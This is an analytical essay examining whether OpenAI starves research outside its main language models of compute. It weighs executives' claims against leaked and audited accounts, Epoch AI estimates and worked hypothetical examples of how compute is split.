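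OpenAI redirected research on world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves, to robotics. The work continues on a smaller scale, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI*. A team that once had its own product now supports a longer-term project with less compute. "Starved" is too strong a word if it means no compute at all.

The evidence is weaker for DALL-E. Its team also felt neglected, but OpenAI still invests in ChatGPT's image generator, which shares the GPT architecture. Researchers who wanted to develop a separate kind of image model, however, lost much of their claim to computing power.

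Criddle's article doesn't name the other projects that OpenAI reportedly wound down, so outsiders can't check whether they were promising research or experiments that had already failed.

### The departures of Peebles and Weil

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who ran the OpenAI for Science unit, announced the same day that he was leaving too, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

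Peebles argued for research away from the main roadmap in his farewell post, which The Verge (2026) quoted. He wrote that it is tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing". Mode collapse is a fault in which a generative model keeps producing the same few outputs. Peebles thought a laboratory could fail in the same way, and that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term". By entropy he meant roughly a healthy amount of disorder, with people pursuing ideas that don't fit the plan.

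In the same post, however, Peebles thanked Altman, Chen and Pachocki, among others, for letting his team pursue unconventional ideas. He wrote that Altman "deeply understands" the need for entropy. Departing executives usually write graciously about their bosses, so his praise counts for somewhat less. But he had no need to praise them for what the critics say they don't do. Most likely, OpenAI did support an unusual project for several years, then withdrew most of that support when compute became tighter and competition stronger.

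Peebles has his own interest in the dispute. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that by September he was planning a start-up with Katzenberg, a Hollywood executive, to train video models for filmmakers.

Weil's exit supports the critics less. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that the company was dismantling OpenAI for Science, and counted it among the side quests. But the unit existed to help scientists use OpenAI's models, so it depended on the main language models rather than competing with them. Closing it shows that OpenAI was cutting separate teams. The third executive to leave that day, Srinivas Narayanan, was chief technology officer for the enterprise business, which the company was expanding. A shortage of compute for exploratory research could easily explain only Peebles's exit, even though three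 exits on one Friday look like a pattern.

### When is a refusal a mistake?

The critics have shown that OpenAI turned down or closed projects outside its main language models, and its own executives largely agree that it did. It is much harder to show that these decisions were wrong, because with a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would have to reject some good projects even if it ranked them all perfectly.

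If an idea that OpenAI refused later succeeded elsewhere, that wouldn't settle whether OpenAI starves exploratory research. Suppose its leaders refuse 20 ideas, each with a 5% chance of working. On average, they will have turned away one that would work, and if somebody else funds all 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. Critics would remember the success and forget the failures. It would also prove little if Tworek's company and Peebles's start-up both failed, because most exploratory research fails.

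Sora may turn out to be a better test, because OpenAI seems to have reconsidered cutting it. By October the company was planning to bring it back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Google and xAI had kept working on video, so competition had not forced every laboratory to make the same cut. A revival would fit Brockman's spring explanation that the decision was about "sequencing and timing". It would also show how a pause can set work back, since OpenAI would have to restart without the person who had led the project.

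## The leadership's case: focus pays for research and improves it

OpenAI's leaders admit that they turn projects down. They argue that this benefits research overall, because revenue from language models pays for more chips and because the company learns most from work on its strongest systems. Mark Chen has also suggested that those systems will soon do research themselves. The leaders count risky work on language models as exploration, which the critics mostly don't.

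### Chen's reply, claim by claim

Chen's answer to the Financial Times, as The Irish Times printed it, is only two sentences long but makes five claims.

| Chen's claim | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, foundational research is central to OpenAI | Statement of priorities | Very little |
| It takes most of the compute and investment | Fact | Spending figures, given a definition of "foundational" |
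| Hundreds of bottom-up projects explore long-horizon questions | Fact | A list of projects and the compute each one gets |
| Putting models into use gives research faster feedback | Cause and effect | Cases where people's use of a model changed the research |
| The research roadmap leads to an automated researcher | Intention and forecast | The dates OpenAI has set |

Chen did not define "foundational research" in the reply. He said the projects explore questions "beyond any single product", but that description also fits some work on language models. A better method of pre-training, for example, would improve ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tools and the models it sells to other companies. If Chen counts such work as foundational, he could be right about the majority while the ten employees are right that work outside language models lost out.

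Two months earlier, he had made a narrower claim on Core Memory, that more compute goes into exploration than into "training the actual artifact", meaning the finished model. That claim compares two parts of R&D compute and leaves out inference. If a company used 60 of its 100 chips to serve users, 30 for experiments and 10 for the final training run, the December claim would be true and the February one false. Company accounts and outside estimates allow a rough test of the broader February claim.

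The figure of "hundreds" of projects is plausible. The leaders' spreadsheet has about 300 entries, so "hundreds" would be at least two-thirds of them, and many are probably small experiments.

Chen gave a reason for the feedback claim in his June interview with Latent Space. He said the field was in an "evals crisis", because models now get nearly full marks on the best-known tests. A company that releases its models can watch people use them for mathematics or programming and see where the models fail and how long a task they can manage. This helps researchers who work on the released models much more than those studying a different kind of system, which has no users yet.

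The value of the feedback also depends on the product. Greg Brockman told Stratechery in September that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", since people who use it in place of a search engine may not benefit from the extra intelligence. With GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI's training on users' preferences made the model popular but did little for its reasoning. Researchers probably learn more from long programming tasks.

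The roadmap Chen referred to has public deadlines, so outsiders can partly check it. In autumn 2025, according to The Information, Pachocki predicted AI systems that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced ones by March 2028. Meeting these deadlines would show that OpenAI had chosen a productive direction, but not how much compute it had spent on other directions.

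### The bet on reasoning models

Chen's best evidence that OpenAI still takes risks is the company's work on reasoning. In 2023 its existing method, pre-training followed by post-training, worked and was improving quickly. Chen told Core Memory that betting on reasoning was "very unpopular" at the time. He told Latent Space that even people inside OpenAI naturally asked why they should do something else "when you have a machine that works".

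Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first convincing results came in mid-2023 from a project named RLSlow. They gave him confidence that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, more than a year later. Chen credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to start, and says getting the whole company behind the idea still took a lot of steering.

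This is a counterexample to the claim that a successful company always chooses the method it knows. GPT-4 was only a few months old and demand for ChatGPT exceeded what OpenAI's chips could serve, but the leaders still funded an idea whose return was uncertain and at least a year away.

But the idea had unusually powerful supporters in the chief scientist and the research director at the time. The episode shows how OpenAI treats an unpopular idea that its heads of research believe in, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company treats one they doubt. Jerry Tworek faced such doubt when he asked for resources for continual learning. People familiar with that dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design was more promising.

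Reasoning was also a smaller risk than some others because it built on language models that OpenAI had already trained. If it had failed, the company would have lost the compute used for the experiments but kept the models. A researcher who wants to replace the underlying design has to build much more before anyone can compare the two designs fairly.

Outsiders also can't tell how many other bets OpenAI made or refused in those years. A company could have one large success by backing many risky ideas, or by backing a single idea and getting lucky.

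### Why focus might produce better research

Pachocki dates the policy of focus to about 2017, well before ChatGPT. Several OpenAI projects had shown steady gains from more computing power, so the company sought far more of it and increasingly built its research around "a small number of very scalable directions". He says its leaders believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier.

Part of Pachocki's argument is that most new algorithms are discoveries "along the path of scaling", and that meaningful progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Chen described the same pattern in June. He said people had repeatedly announced that pre-training had reached a limit, and each time OpenAI had found an engineering technique or a research insight that got past it. If this is how the field works, a company that divides its chips among many small projects will miss discoveries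 that only appear in large ones.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that gives most of its compute to ideas that scale will make most of its discoveries with those ideas, regardless of what it might have found by pursuing others.

Critics can also use this history. Pachocki lists the projects that persuaded OpenAI in 2017: self-play (in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself), robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", a language model of an older type that preceded the GPT series. OpenAI could choose language models because it had been working on several things at once, and it was apparently not obvious at the time which would matter most.

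Brockman argues for focus because compute is scarce. He told Stratechery that OpenAI has to prune its work and "pick the areas that all synergize together". He wants the company to build one system that people use at home and at work.

A hypothetical example shows how focus can help. Suppose OpenAI can make five improvements in a year, each making a system 10% better. If all five go into one system, it ends the year 61% better, because the gains compound. If three go into a language model and two into a separate video model, the first improves by only 33% and the second by 21%.

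The multiplication also makes a failure more damaging. If the single system has an unnoticed limit, it holds back all five improvements at once. With two separate designs, the second might still be improving. Brockman's case is therefore strongest for work with known benefits and weakest for exploratory research, which is partly meant to find out whether the main design has such a limit. Both considerations applied to Sora, which OpenAI cancelled partly on these grounds.

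OpenAI's leaders also pass over improvements to language models that they expect to work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing more on it, but has chosen not to because automating AI research and working on alignment are more urgent. This suggests that the leaders are following a plan and not only taking the next easy gain.

### ChatGPT as a source of money for research

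Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, made the financial argument two weeks before Chen's reply. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to a loop in which compute produces better models, better models make better products, more people adopt those products, and their payments buy more compute.

She supported this with figures for three years. The compute figures are in gigawatts of electrical power and cover the whole company, including inference.

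| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | over $10 billion |

OpenAI's revenue and compute both grew about tenfold, so revenue per gigawatt hardly changed. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought customers and revenue sooner. That is likely, given how often OpenAI has had to limit its services, but the figures alone don't establish it, because they would look much the same if sales had grown for other reasons and OpenAI had spent the proceeds on chips.

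Growth on this scale can increase research compute even if research gets a smaller share. Suppose R&D took 60% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 40% in 2025. These shares are invented, but with Friar's totals they would mean that R&D compute rose from 0.36 to 0.76 gigawatts. If exploratory research outside the main line fell from 5% of the total to 1%, its compute would have dropped from 30 megawatts to 19, even though the company's total tripled. Chen could then truthfully describe a research division with twice the chips even though researchers outside language models had their compute cut.

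The loop also takes time, because OpenAI orders its compute far ahead. Money ChatGPT earned in December 2025 could not have bought many chips for January, so the loop could not relieve the shortage during the code red. The code red may still have protected later research budgets, because OpenAI would find it harder to pay for its next data centre if it lost users to Google.

In Friar's account, research contributes by improving the models, which applies mostly to main-line research. A project that won't affect any product for five years uses money from the loop throughout that time and returns nothing. Friar explains how OpenAI could afford such a project, but gives its leaders no reason to choose it. She wrote that the company's focus for 2026 was "practical adoption", meaning closing the gap between what AI can do and how people use it every day.

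The investor Jenny Xiao defends OpenAI on different grounds. She thinks users' habits now protect it better than research does, and she told the Financial Times that the company is turning its technical lead into a platform that people find hard to leave.

If Xiao is right, it makes sense to spend heavily on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personal features, as Altman asked in the code red. If anything, her view makes it harder to explain Chen's claim that long-term research takes most of the compute, since a company that relies on its users' habits has less commercial need for a large research budget. Chen argued almost the opposite on Core Memory, where he called OpenAI a pure research company at its core and said that if it wins at research, "the value is easy to create".

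Xiao's view doesn't fit well with Friar's loop either, since Friar expects better models to bring in more users. If people stay mainly out of habit, that link is weaker, and so is the financial case for improving the models. Brockman comes closer to combining the two views. He called ChatGPT's billion users "an investment" that will prove worthwhile as more capable models reach them, though he also saw some truth in the complaint that OpenAI was late to AI agents.

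### If models will soon do the research

Chen told Latent Space that the field still needs some completely new bets, "but probably not that many". He expects models to come up with more of the innovations themselves and eventually to carry on research without help. He said the important question is whether any big bets remain before then. He thinks the window for them is small, though OpenAI is still trying some fairly significant ideas.

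Chen didn't say what this means for dividing compute, but it could matter a good deal. Normally, a company that refuses an exploratory project loses whatever it would have learned. If an automated researcher arrives in two years and can test ideas far faster than people can, refusing the project may only delay that learning a little. The company might even explore more in the end by using all its chips to build the automated researcher sooner.

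Brockman said OpenAI's engineers let a model keep improving the design of the company's own chip for a month before a deadline, without stopping to study each change. They later found that it had made improvements that were on their list but that they would never have reached. Work that people do today can also lose its value when a stronger model appears. Brockman said some instructions that staff had painstakingly written for earlier models made the newest one, Astra, perform worse.

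Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave a similar timeline in *Import AI 455* (2026), putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. OpenAI had met its research-intern target by September 2026, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, its agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

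Whether projects outside the main line should wait depends heavily on how much compute they would use. Suppose they would use 2% of OpenAI's research chips and complete two tests a month. Between Chen's interview in June 2026 and the target of March 2028, they would complete 42. If the main line gets that 2% instead, and its progress is proportional to its compute, the automated researcher would arrive about 13 days early. To make up the loss, the automated researcher would have to complete 42 tests in those 13 days with the same chips, which is about fifty times the rate of two a month.

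If the projects would use 20% of the chips, giving them up brings the date forward by about four months, and five times the old rate is enough. So the argument is much stronger against a large exploratory programme than against a small one, and many of the employees' complaints were about grants too small to validate an idea. The arithmetic leaves out the advantage of having an automated researcher before Google or Anthropic does, which would help the leaders' case.

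A fiftyfold increase would be hard to reach because an automated researcher can make up for a shortage of people more easily than a shortage of chips, which experiments still need. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. To achieve that increase, the automated researcher would have to design tests that need far less computing power or choose much better ideas to test.

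Choosing ideas is also the part of research that OpenAI has automated least. The company says people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce. According to The Decoder, Pachocki said in March that in a weekend AI could finish experiments that once took him a week to code, but he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". An automated researcher with the same priorities could simply do more work on the main line of research.

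The argument's most serious weakness is that it assumes language models will keep improving enough to succeed. Exploratory work on other designs is partly insurance against their reaching a limit. If they do, the automated researcher may arrive late or never, leaving OpenAI with neither the researcher nor the results of the projects it refused. The leaders can't answer this by predicting that language models will do research well, because that is what's in doubt. They can point to the models' strong record so far and argue that the insurance isn't worth the computing power. Clark's estimate leaves up to a 40% chance that full automation won't happen by the end of 2028, though much of that may just be delay. Brockman, asked about leaving work for future AI to do, said it always takes "a little bit longer than you expect".

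The delay might also be deliberate. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. A slowdown could free chips for other kinds of research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons in August, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. But growth in reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so most of the freed capacity stayed on the main line of research.

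## Whether most of OpenAI's compute goes to research

To check Mark Chen's claim that long-term, foundational research takes most of OpenAI's compute, outsiders can ask separately whether R&D as a whole uses more compute than inference and how much of that R&D can reasonably be called foundational. Accountants and outside analysts use "R&D" broadly enough to include both routine tests of the next ChatGPT model and experiments on new kinds of learning. Readers can therefore use their figures to compare R&D with inference roughly, but can learn very little from them about how much of the R&D is foundational.

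### The estimate for 2024

The research group Epoch AI estimated that 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D. It used documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that The Information and The New York Times later described. OpenAI put its spending for the year at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Because the $1 billion was only one year's share of the research cost, OpenAI must have spent more than that on research compute in 2024 itself. Epoch AI assumed that the company spread the cost over two years, which would make the 2024 figure $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for R&D, out of a total of $6.8 billion.

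The assumption about amortisation makes little difference. R&D's share would be 69% if OpenAI had not spread the cost, and 77% if it had done so over three years. A bigger weakness is that the documents contained a forecast for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI has also never explained how it separates "training" from "research" compute, which is why Epoch AI added the two together.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It thinks the largest, for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. Adding the other models brought the total to roughly $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

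### 2025: close to an even split

By 2025, R&D's lead over inference had mostly disappeared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) put that year's split between the two at roughly even, based on reported figures.

Other published figures also put R&D at about half of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025, and Sacra, a firm that compiles data on private companies, puts inference at $8.4 billion. Together, these figures would give R&D 52%. Press reports put OpenAI's whole cloud bill at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Subtracting Sacra's inference figure leaves R&D with 48%. The highest estimate is 60%, from *Can AI companies become profitable?* by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), who assumed that inference took the other 40% of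 compute when they estimated the profits from GPT-5.

None of these figures includes the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this might add about 25% to OpenAI's total. If it all counted as inference, a 50% share for R&D would fall to 40%. But OpenAI does not control those chips and could not have used them for research, so it makes sense to exclude them in this dispute.

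R&D's share of compute therefore fell a good deal between 2024 and 2025, while spending on it nearly doubled. Chen's claim that foundational research takes a clear majority of OpenAI's compute requires R&D to have well over half. If the split was even in 2025, the claim cannot have been true for that year, however broadly he defines foundational research.

### The audited accounts

A better source appeared in June 2026, when Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, leaked to him, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a prominent critic of the AI industry, but according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, the Financial Times checked the documents and reported the same totals.

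| Cost, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| R&D as a share of the total | 63% | 56% |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, which for OpenAI is largely inference. In 2025, OpenAI spent more than two and a half times as much on R&D. Chen spoke of "compute and investment", and the investment part of his claim holds if "investment" means spending and all R&D counts as foundational.

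The table is less useful for measuring compute because R&D also includes researchers' pay, so a company could report a large R&D budget and still give its researchers too few chips. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI gave employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, on top of salaries that averaged about $310,000.

### What OpenAI paid Microsoft

The same documents give a closer measure of compute, because they divide by purpose what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, in 2025.

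| How OpenAI booked the payment | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 62% |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 35% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 3% |
| General and administrative | 0.04 | under 1% |
| Total | 17.21 | |

Microsoft does not employ OpenAI's researchers, so their pay no longer distorts the comparison. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion is most likely the cost of training models. On this evidence, R&D took most of OpenAI's compute in 2025, by a fairly wide margin.

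Some of the money was probably not for compute, though. Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion revenue, or $2.6 billion. Sevilla and colleagues note that a company would normally book such payments under cost of revenue. If all of that $2.6 billion is part of the $6.05 billion, R&D's share of the remaining payments rises to 73%. The revenue share could also explain how OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in a year when its total cloud bill was reportedly $16 billion.

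OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, including CoreWeave and Oracle, but its published accounts do not show what it used them for. The $8.6 billion of R&D spending that did not go to Microsoft can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on R&D compute. According to the figures Sevilla and colleagues use, salaries, benefits and shares cost about $7.5 billion across the company. If 60% of that was for R&D staff, about $4 billion remains for data, equipment and other suppliers' chips. If all of that $4 billion went to chips, R&D compute would be about $14.7 billion, or two-thirds of the combined total of R&D compute and the full $7.5 billion cost of revenue.

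A lower limit depends on ChatGPT's free users.

### Where the cost of free users might be

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI could count the cost of serving them as a cost of revenue or, since some later subscribe, as advertising. If it counted that cost as advertising, its cost of revenue would understate what it spends on inference, and research would look larger by comparison.

Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had done this. They cited reports from The Information that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it for paying users, which left around $4 billion for free users. Reported sales and marketing spending had also jumped from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, and inference for free users seemed a good explanation for the increase.

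The audited accounts weaken that argument because they show sales and marketing spending of $1.11 billion in 2024, which makes the jump much smaller. The payments to Microsoft weaken it more, because OpenAI booked only $0.53 billion of them as sales and marketing, too little to cover $4 billion of free use. But a marketing department is unlikely to need half a billion dollars of cloud computing, so that amount may well include some inference for free users.

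PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, counts the cost of serving free users as cost of revenue instead. It estimates the cost of their inference at about $2.9 billion, and says no public disclosure gives the figure. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* interprets the accounts the same way, and concludes that OpenAI earns more from ChatGPT than it spends on all its users, including free ones.

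The figures are only just consistent with this. Subtracting $4.5 billion for paying users from the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $3 billion, almost exactly PitchBook's estimate. But Microsoft's share of revenue would probably have to come out of the same $3 billion. At the full 20%, that share would use up nearly all of the $3 billion, and OpenAI would have to record the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

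OpenAI most likely splits the cost and counts a large part of it as cost of revenue. Profit margins reported in the press do not settle this, since they often cover different customers. For example, the "compute margin" that Fortune (2025) described covers only paid accounts.

R&D's share would be lowest if OpenAI had served all its free users on other suppliers' chips, spent $4 billion on those chips, and done no R&D on them. The $10.59 billion for R&D would then be half of a $21.2 billion total. That scenario is unlikely because it assigns all the uncertain spending to inference. So if the accounts classify compute correctly, R&D took between half and two-thirds of it in 2025.

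### Inference inside the research budget

An earlier leak casts some doubt on that condition. Zitron reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference with Microsoft in the first nine months of 2025. But in all of 2025, it paid Microsoft only $6.62 billion for everything other than R&D. If both documents are right, OpenAI must have booked at least $2 billion of inference as R&D.

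This may be proper, because reinforcement learning and making synthetic data both involve a lot of inference. Microsoft's billing system might record that work as inference while OpenAI's accountants record it as R&D. OpenAI may also have booked part of the cost of serving free users as R&D, which would undermine the claim that most of its compute goes to research, but nobody has published evidence of that.

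The answer could depend on whether compute is sorted by type of computation or by purpose. If OpenAI spent as much on inference with Microsoft in the fourth quarter as in the third, $3.65 billion, its total for the year would be $12.3 billion, or 72% of everything it paid Microsoft. Inference could then account for most of the compute by type, even if research accounted for most of it by purpose.

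The earlier leak deserves less weight than the audited accounts. The leak also shows what OpenAI paid Microsoft under their revenue-sharing deal. At a 20% rate, those payments would imply revenue of only about $4.3 billion for the nine months, while the audited figure for the full year is three times that. Zitron also could not reconcile the leaked figures with other reports.

### Figures for 2026

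In the first quarter of 2026, when Chen made his claim, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on R&D and $3.5 billion on inference, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* adds that the operating loss was $9.3 billion and that employees received over $2.3 billion in shares. Revenue and loss together imply total costs of $15 billion, so R&D took 57% of spending, about the same as in 2025.

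Subtracting all share-based pay from R&D spending leaves $6.3 billion, though R&D probably included only part of that pay. The $6.3 billion is 64% of the combined total for R&D and inference. Removing salaries as well would lower that share somewhat. All these numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* notes that the company did not comment publicly on the details.

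The code red covered the first weeks of that quarter. If Altman's order had moved a lot of money from research to serving users, R&D's share of costs should have dropped, but it didn't. However, a quarterly total wouldn't show a few weeks of disruption or a shift from one kind of research to another, which is what the ten employees described.

*OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's figure of $6.7 billion for OpenAI's second-quarter revenue but gives no figure for research. 张 puts the operating loss for the quarter at $12.3 billion. Total costs therefore rose by about $4 billion in three months, but these reports do not show how much of the increase went to R&D.

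OpenAI's plans suggest that R&D would keep its majority of compute for the rest of the year. Epoch AI reported that Greg Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would leave R&D with 72%. That projection looks low, because it is barely four times the first quarter's inference spending and OpenAI's sales have grown since. Inference spending can also be estimated from revenue. OpenAI put its 2026 revenue at roughly $36 billion in a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If cost of revenue stays at the first quarter's 61% of sales, it will come to $22 billion, and R&D will get 56% of the compute.

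A share prospectus could show how much OpenAI spends on R&D compute. OpenAI has submitted one to the US regulator, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published separate figures for R&D compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. If OpenAI did the same, outsiders would no longer have to subtract salaries from R&D spending or guess what it bought from other suppliers.

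### Most R&D compute does not go into the finished model

The prospectuses from MiniMax and Z.ai also help assess Chen's remark to Core Memory in December 2025 that exploration gets more compute than training the finished model. He was arguing that OpenAI, unlike other big laboratories, has always put exploratory research at its centre and does not try to replicate others' results.

The comparison is almost certainly correct if exploration means all R&D compute outside the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 this exploration came to about $4.5 billion and the final runs to $0.5 billion. The estimate is weaker evidence that OpenAI is unusually exploratory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for the two Chinese companies. They took R&D compute from the prospectuses and estimated the cost of final runs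 from the size of each company's released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected a company behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from others. MiniMax may be such a company. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which MiniMax could train on. Yet MiniMax still spent over three-quarters of its R&D compute on work other than final training runs. Developing a large model evidently takes a lot of trial and error, whether or not the company is looking for new ideas.

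These are shares of spending. Final runs keep their chips busier than experiments do, since experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging. If a chip did twice as much work per dollar in final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% share of spending would be about 17% of the computation, and Chen's comparison would still hold easily.

The bigger problem is what Chen counts as exploration. Denain and Wu list scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research among the uses of the other 90%. A team that trains ten small versions of the next GPT model to choose its settings is doing main-line work with fairly predictable results, but the compute it uses counts toward the larger side of Chen's comparison, just as a search for a new paradigm would.

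### How both sides could be right

A company can use most of its compute for research and still leave little for work outside language models. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 units of compute gives 60 to R&D. Final training runs take 6 of those 60 units, the same one-tenth share as at OpenAI in 2024. Of the remaining 54, 95% goes to experiments on language models, including preparing their training data, which leaves 2.7 units for other research.

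| Use (invented) | Units |
|---|---|
| Inference | 40 |
| Final training runs | 6 |
| Experiments on language models | 51.3 |
| Everything else in R&D | 2.7 |

The head of research can truthfully say that most of the company's compute goes to R&D and that experiments use nine times as much as final runs, even though researchers who work on anything other than language models have almost no compute to apply for. If the last row had been 10.8 units a year earlier, those researchers would have lost three-quarters of their compute while R&D's share stayed at 60%.

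In the same example, foundational research would need over 50 of the 54 units outside the final runs to take more than half of all compute. Chen's claim would fail if just 4 of those units went to routine work, such as evaluating the next release or adjusting its tone. The margin could be a little wider at OpenAI, where R&D may have had up to two-thirds of compute, but it would still be narrow. The claim is much more plausible if it covers only the compute Chen's own division controls, which excludes inference. Foundational research would then need only a little over 30 of the 60 units. In either case, "foundational" would have to include a great deal of exploratory work on the main line.

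The example supports the critics less when the share is converted into chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. A 2.7% share would equal about 47,000 H100s, compared with about 103,000 in OpenAI's entire stock two years earlier. So a tiny percentage could still support a serious research programme, depending on how many projects shared it and how much each needed.

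Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentage, and the published accounts don't list it. Compute is hard to estimate even for a product that OpenAI released. Epoch AI's high estimate for Sora Turbo's final training run is a hundred times its low estimate. The low estimate is a tenth of the low estimate for GPT-4o, and the high estimate is twice GPT-4o's high estimate. The run may have been a minor expense in 2024 or one of the largest training runs of the year. Compute for the experiments behind Sora Turbo, and for projects that OpenAI never released, is even harder to estimate.

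### Researchers as users of inference

The line between research and inference has also become less clear because OpenAI's researchers now run its models all day for their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay. That is enough to rent 50 GPUs around the clock at $2 per GPU-hour. OpenAI's own cost is lower because its prices include a profit margin.

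When an agent writes code for an experiment, the chips do the same work as when ChatGPT answers a customer. Because the purpose is research, OpenAI could reasonably book the cost as R&D, which would add to research's majority share. A researcher could incur large computing costs this way without training a model.

These sums are still small for OpenAI as a whole. If 500 researchers each used the median of $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the annual total would be $300 million, or 0.6% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The average may be well above the median if a few people run large teams of agents, but even at five times the median, the total would be only 3%. So far, this use of AI affects what an individual researcher can do more than it affects how OpenAI divides its compute between R&D and inference.

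## How much compute it takes to test a new idea

Some OpenAI researchers complained that they received too little compute to validate their work. The amount needed depends on the idea, and a test may cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to many millions. This variation applies to all exploratory research, including untested ideas about the main language models.

### From small runs to large ones

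Suppose a researcher has a new method that might make pre-training more efficient. Trying it on a full-sized model would take a great deal of compute, so the researcher first trains several small models with the new method and several with the old one. The researcher plots each model's error against the compute used to train it, fits a curve for each method, and extends both curves to larger sizes. The gap between the curves is an estimate of how much compute the new method saves.

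The researcher then trains larger models to check whether the saving grows, stays the same or disappears. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In the invented results below, 1.4 means the old method needs 1.4 times as much compute as the new one to do equally well.

| Method (invented) | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
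| A: the gain grows | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| B: the gain holds | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C: the gain vanishes | 1.4 | 1.15 | 1.0 |

If all three projects run out of compute after the smallest size, project C looks best, although it is useless at the largest. A grant is too small to validate an idea if it runs out before the researcher can tell these cases apart, or if it covers only one run of each method. Training starts from random numbers, so a lucky start can look like an improvement.

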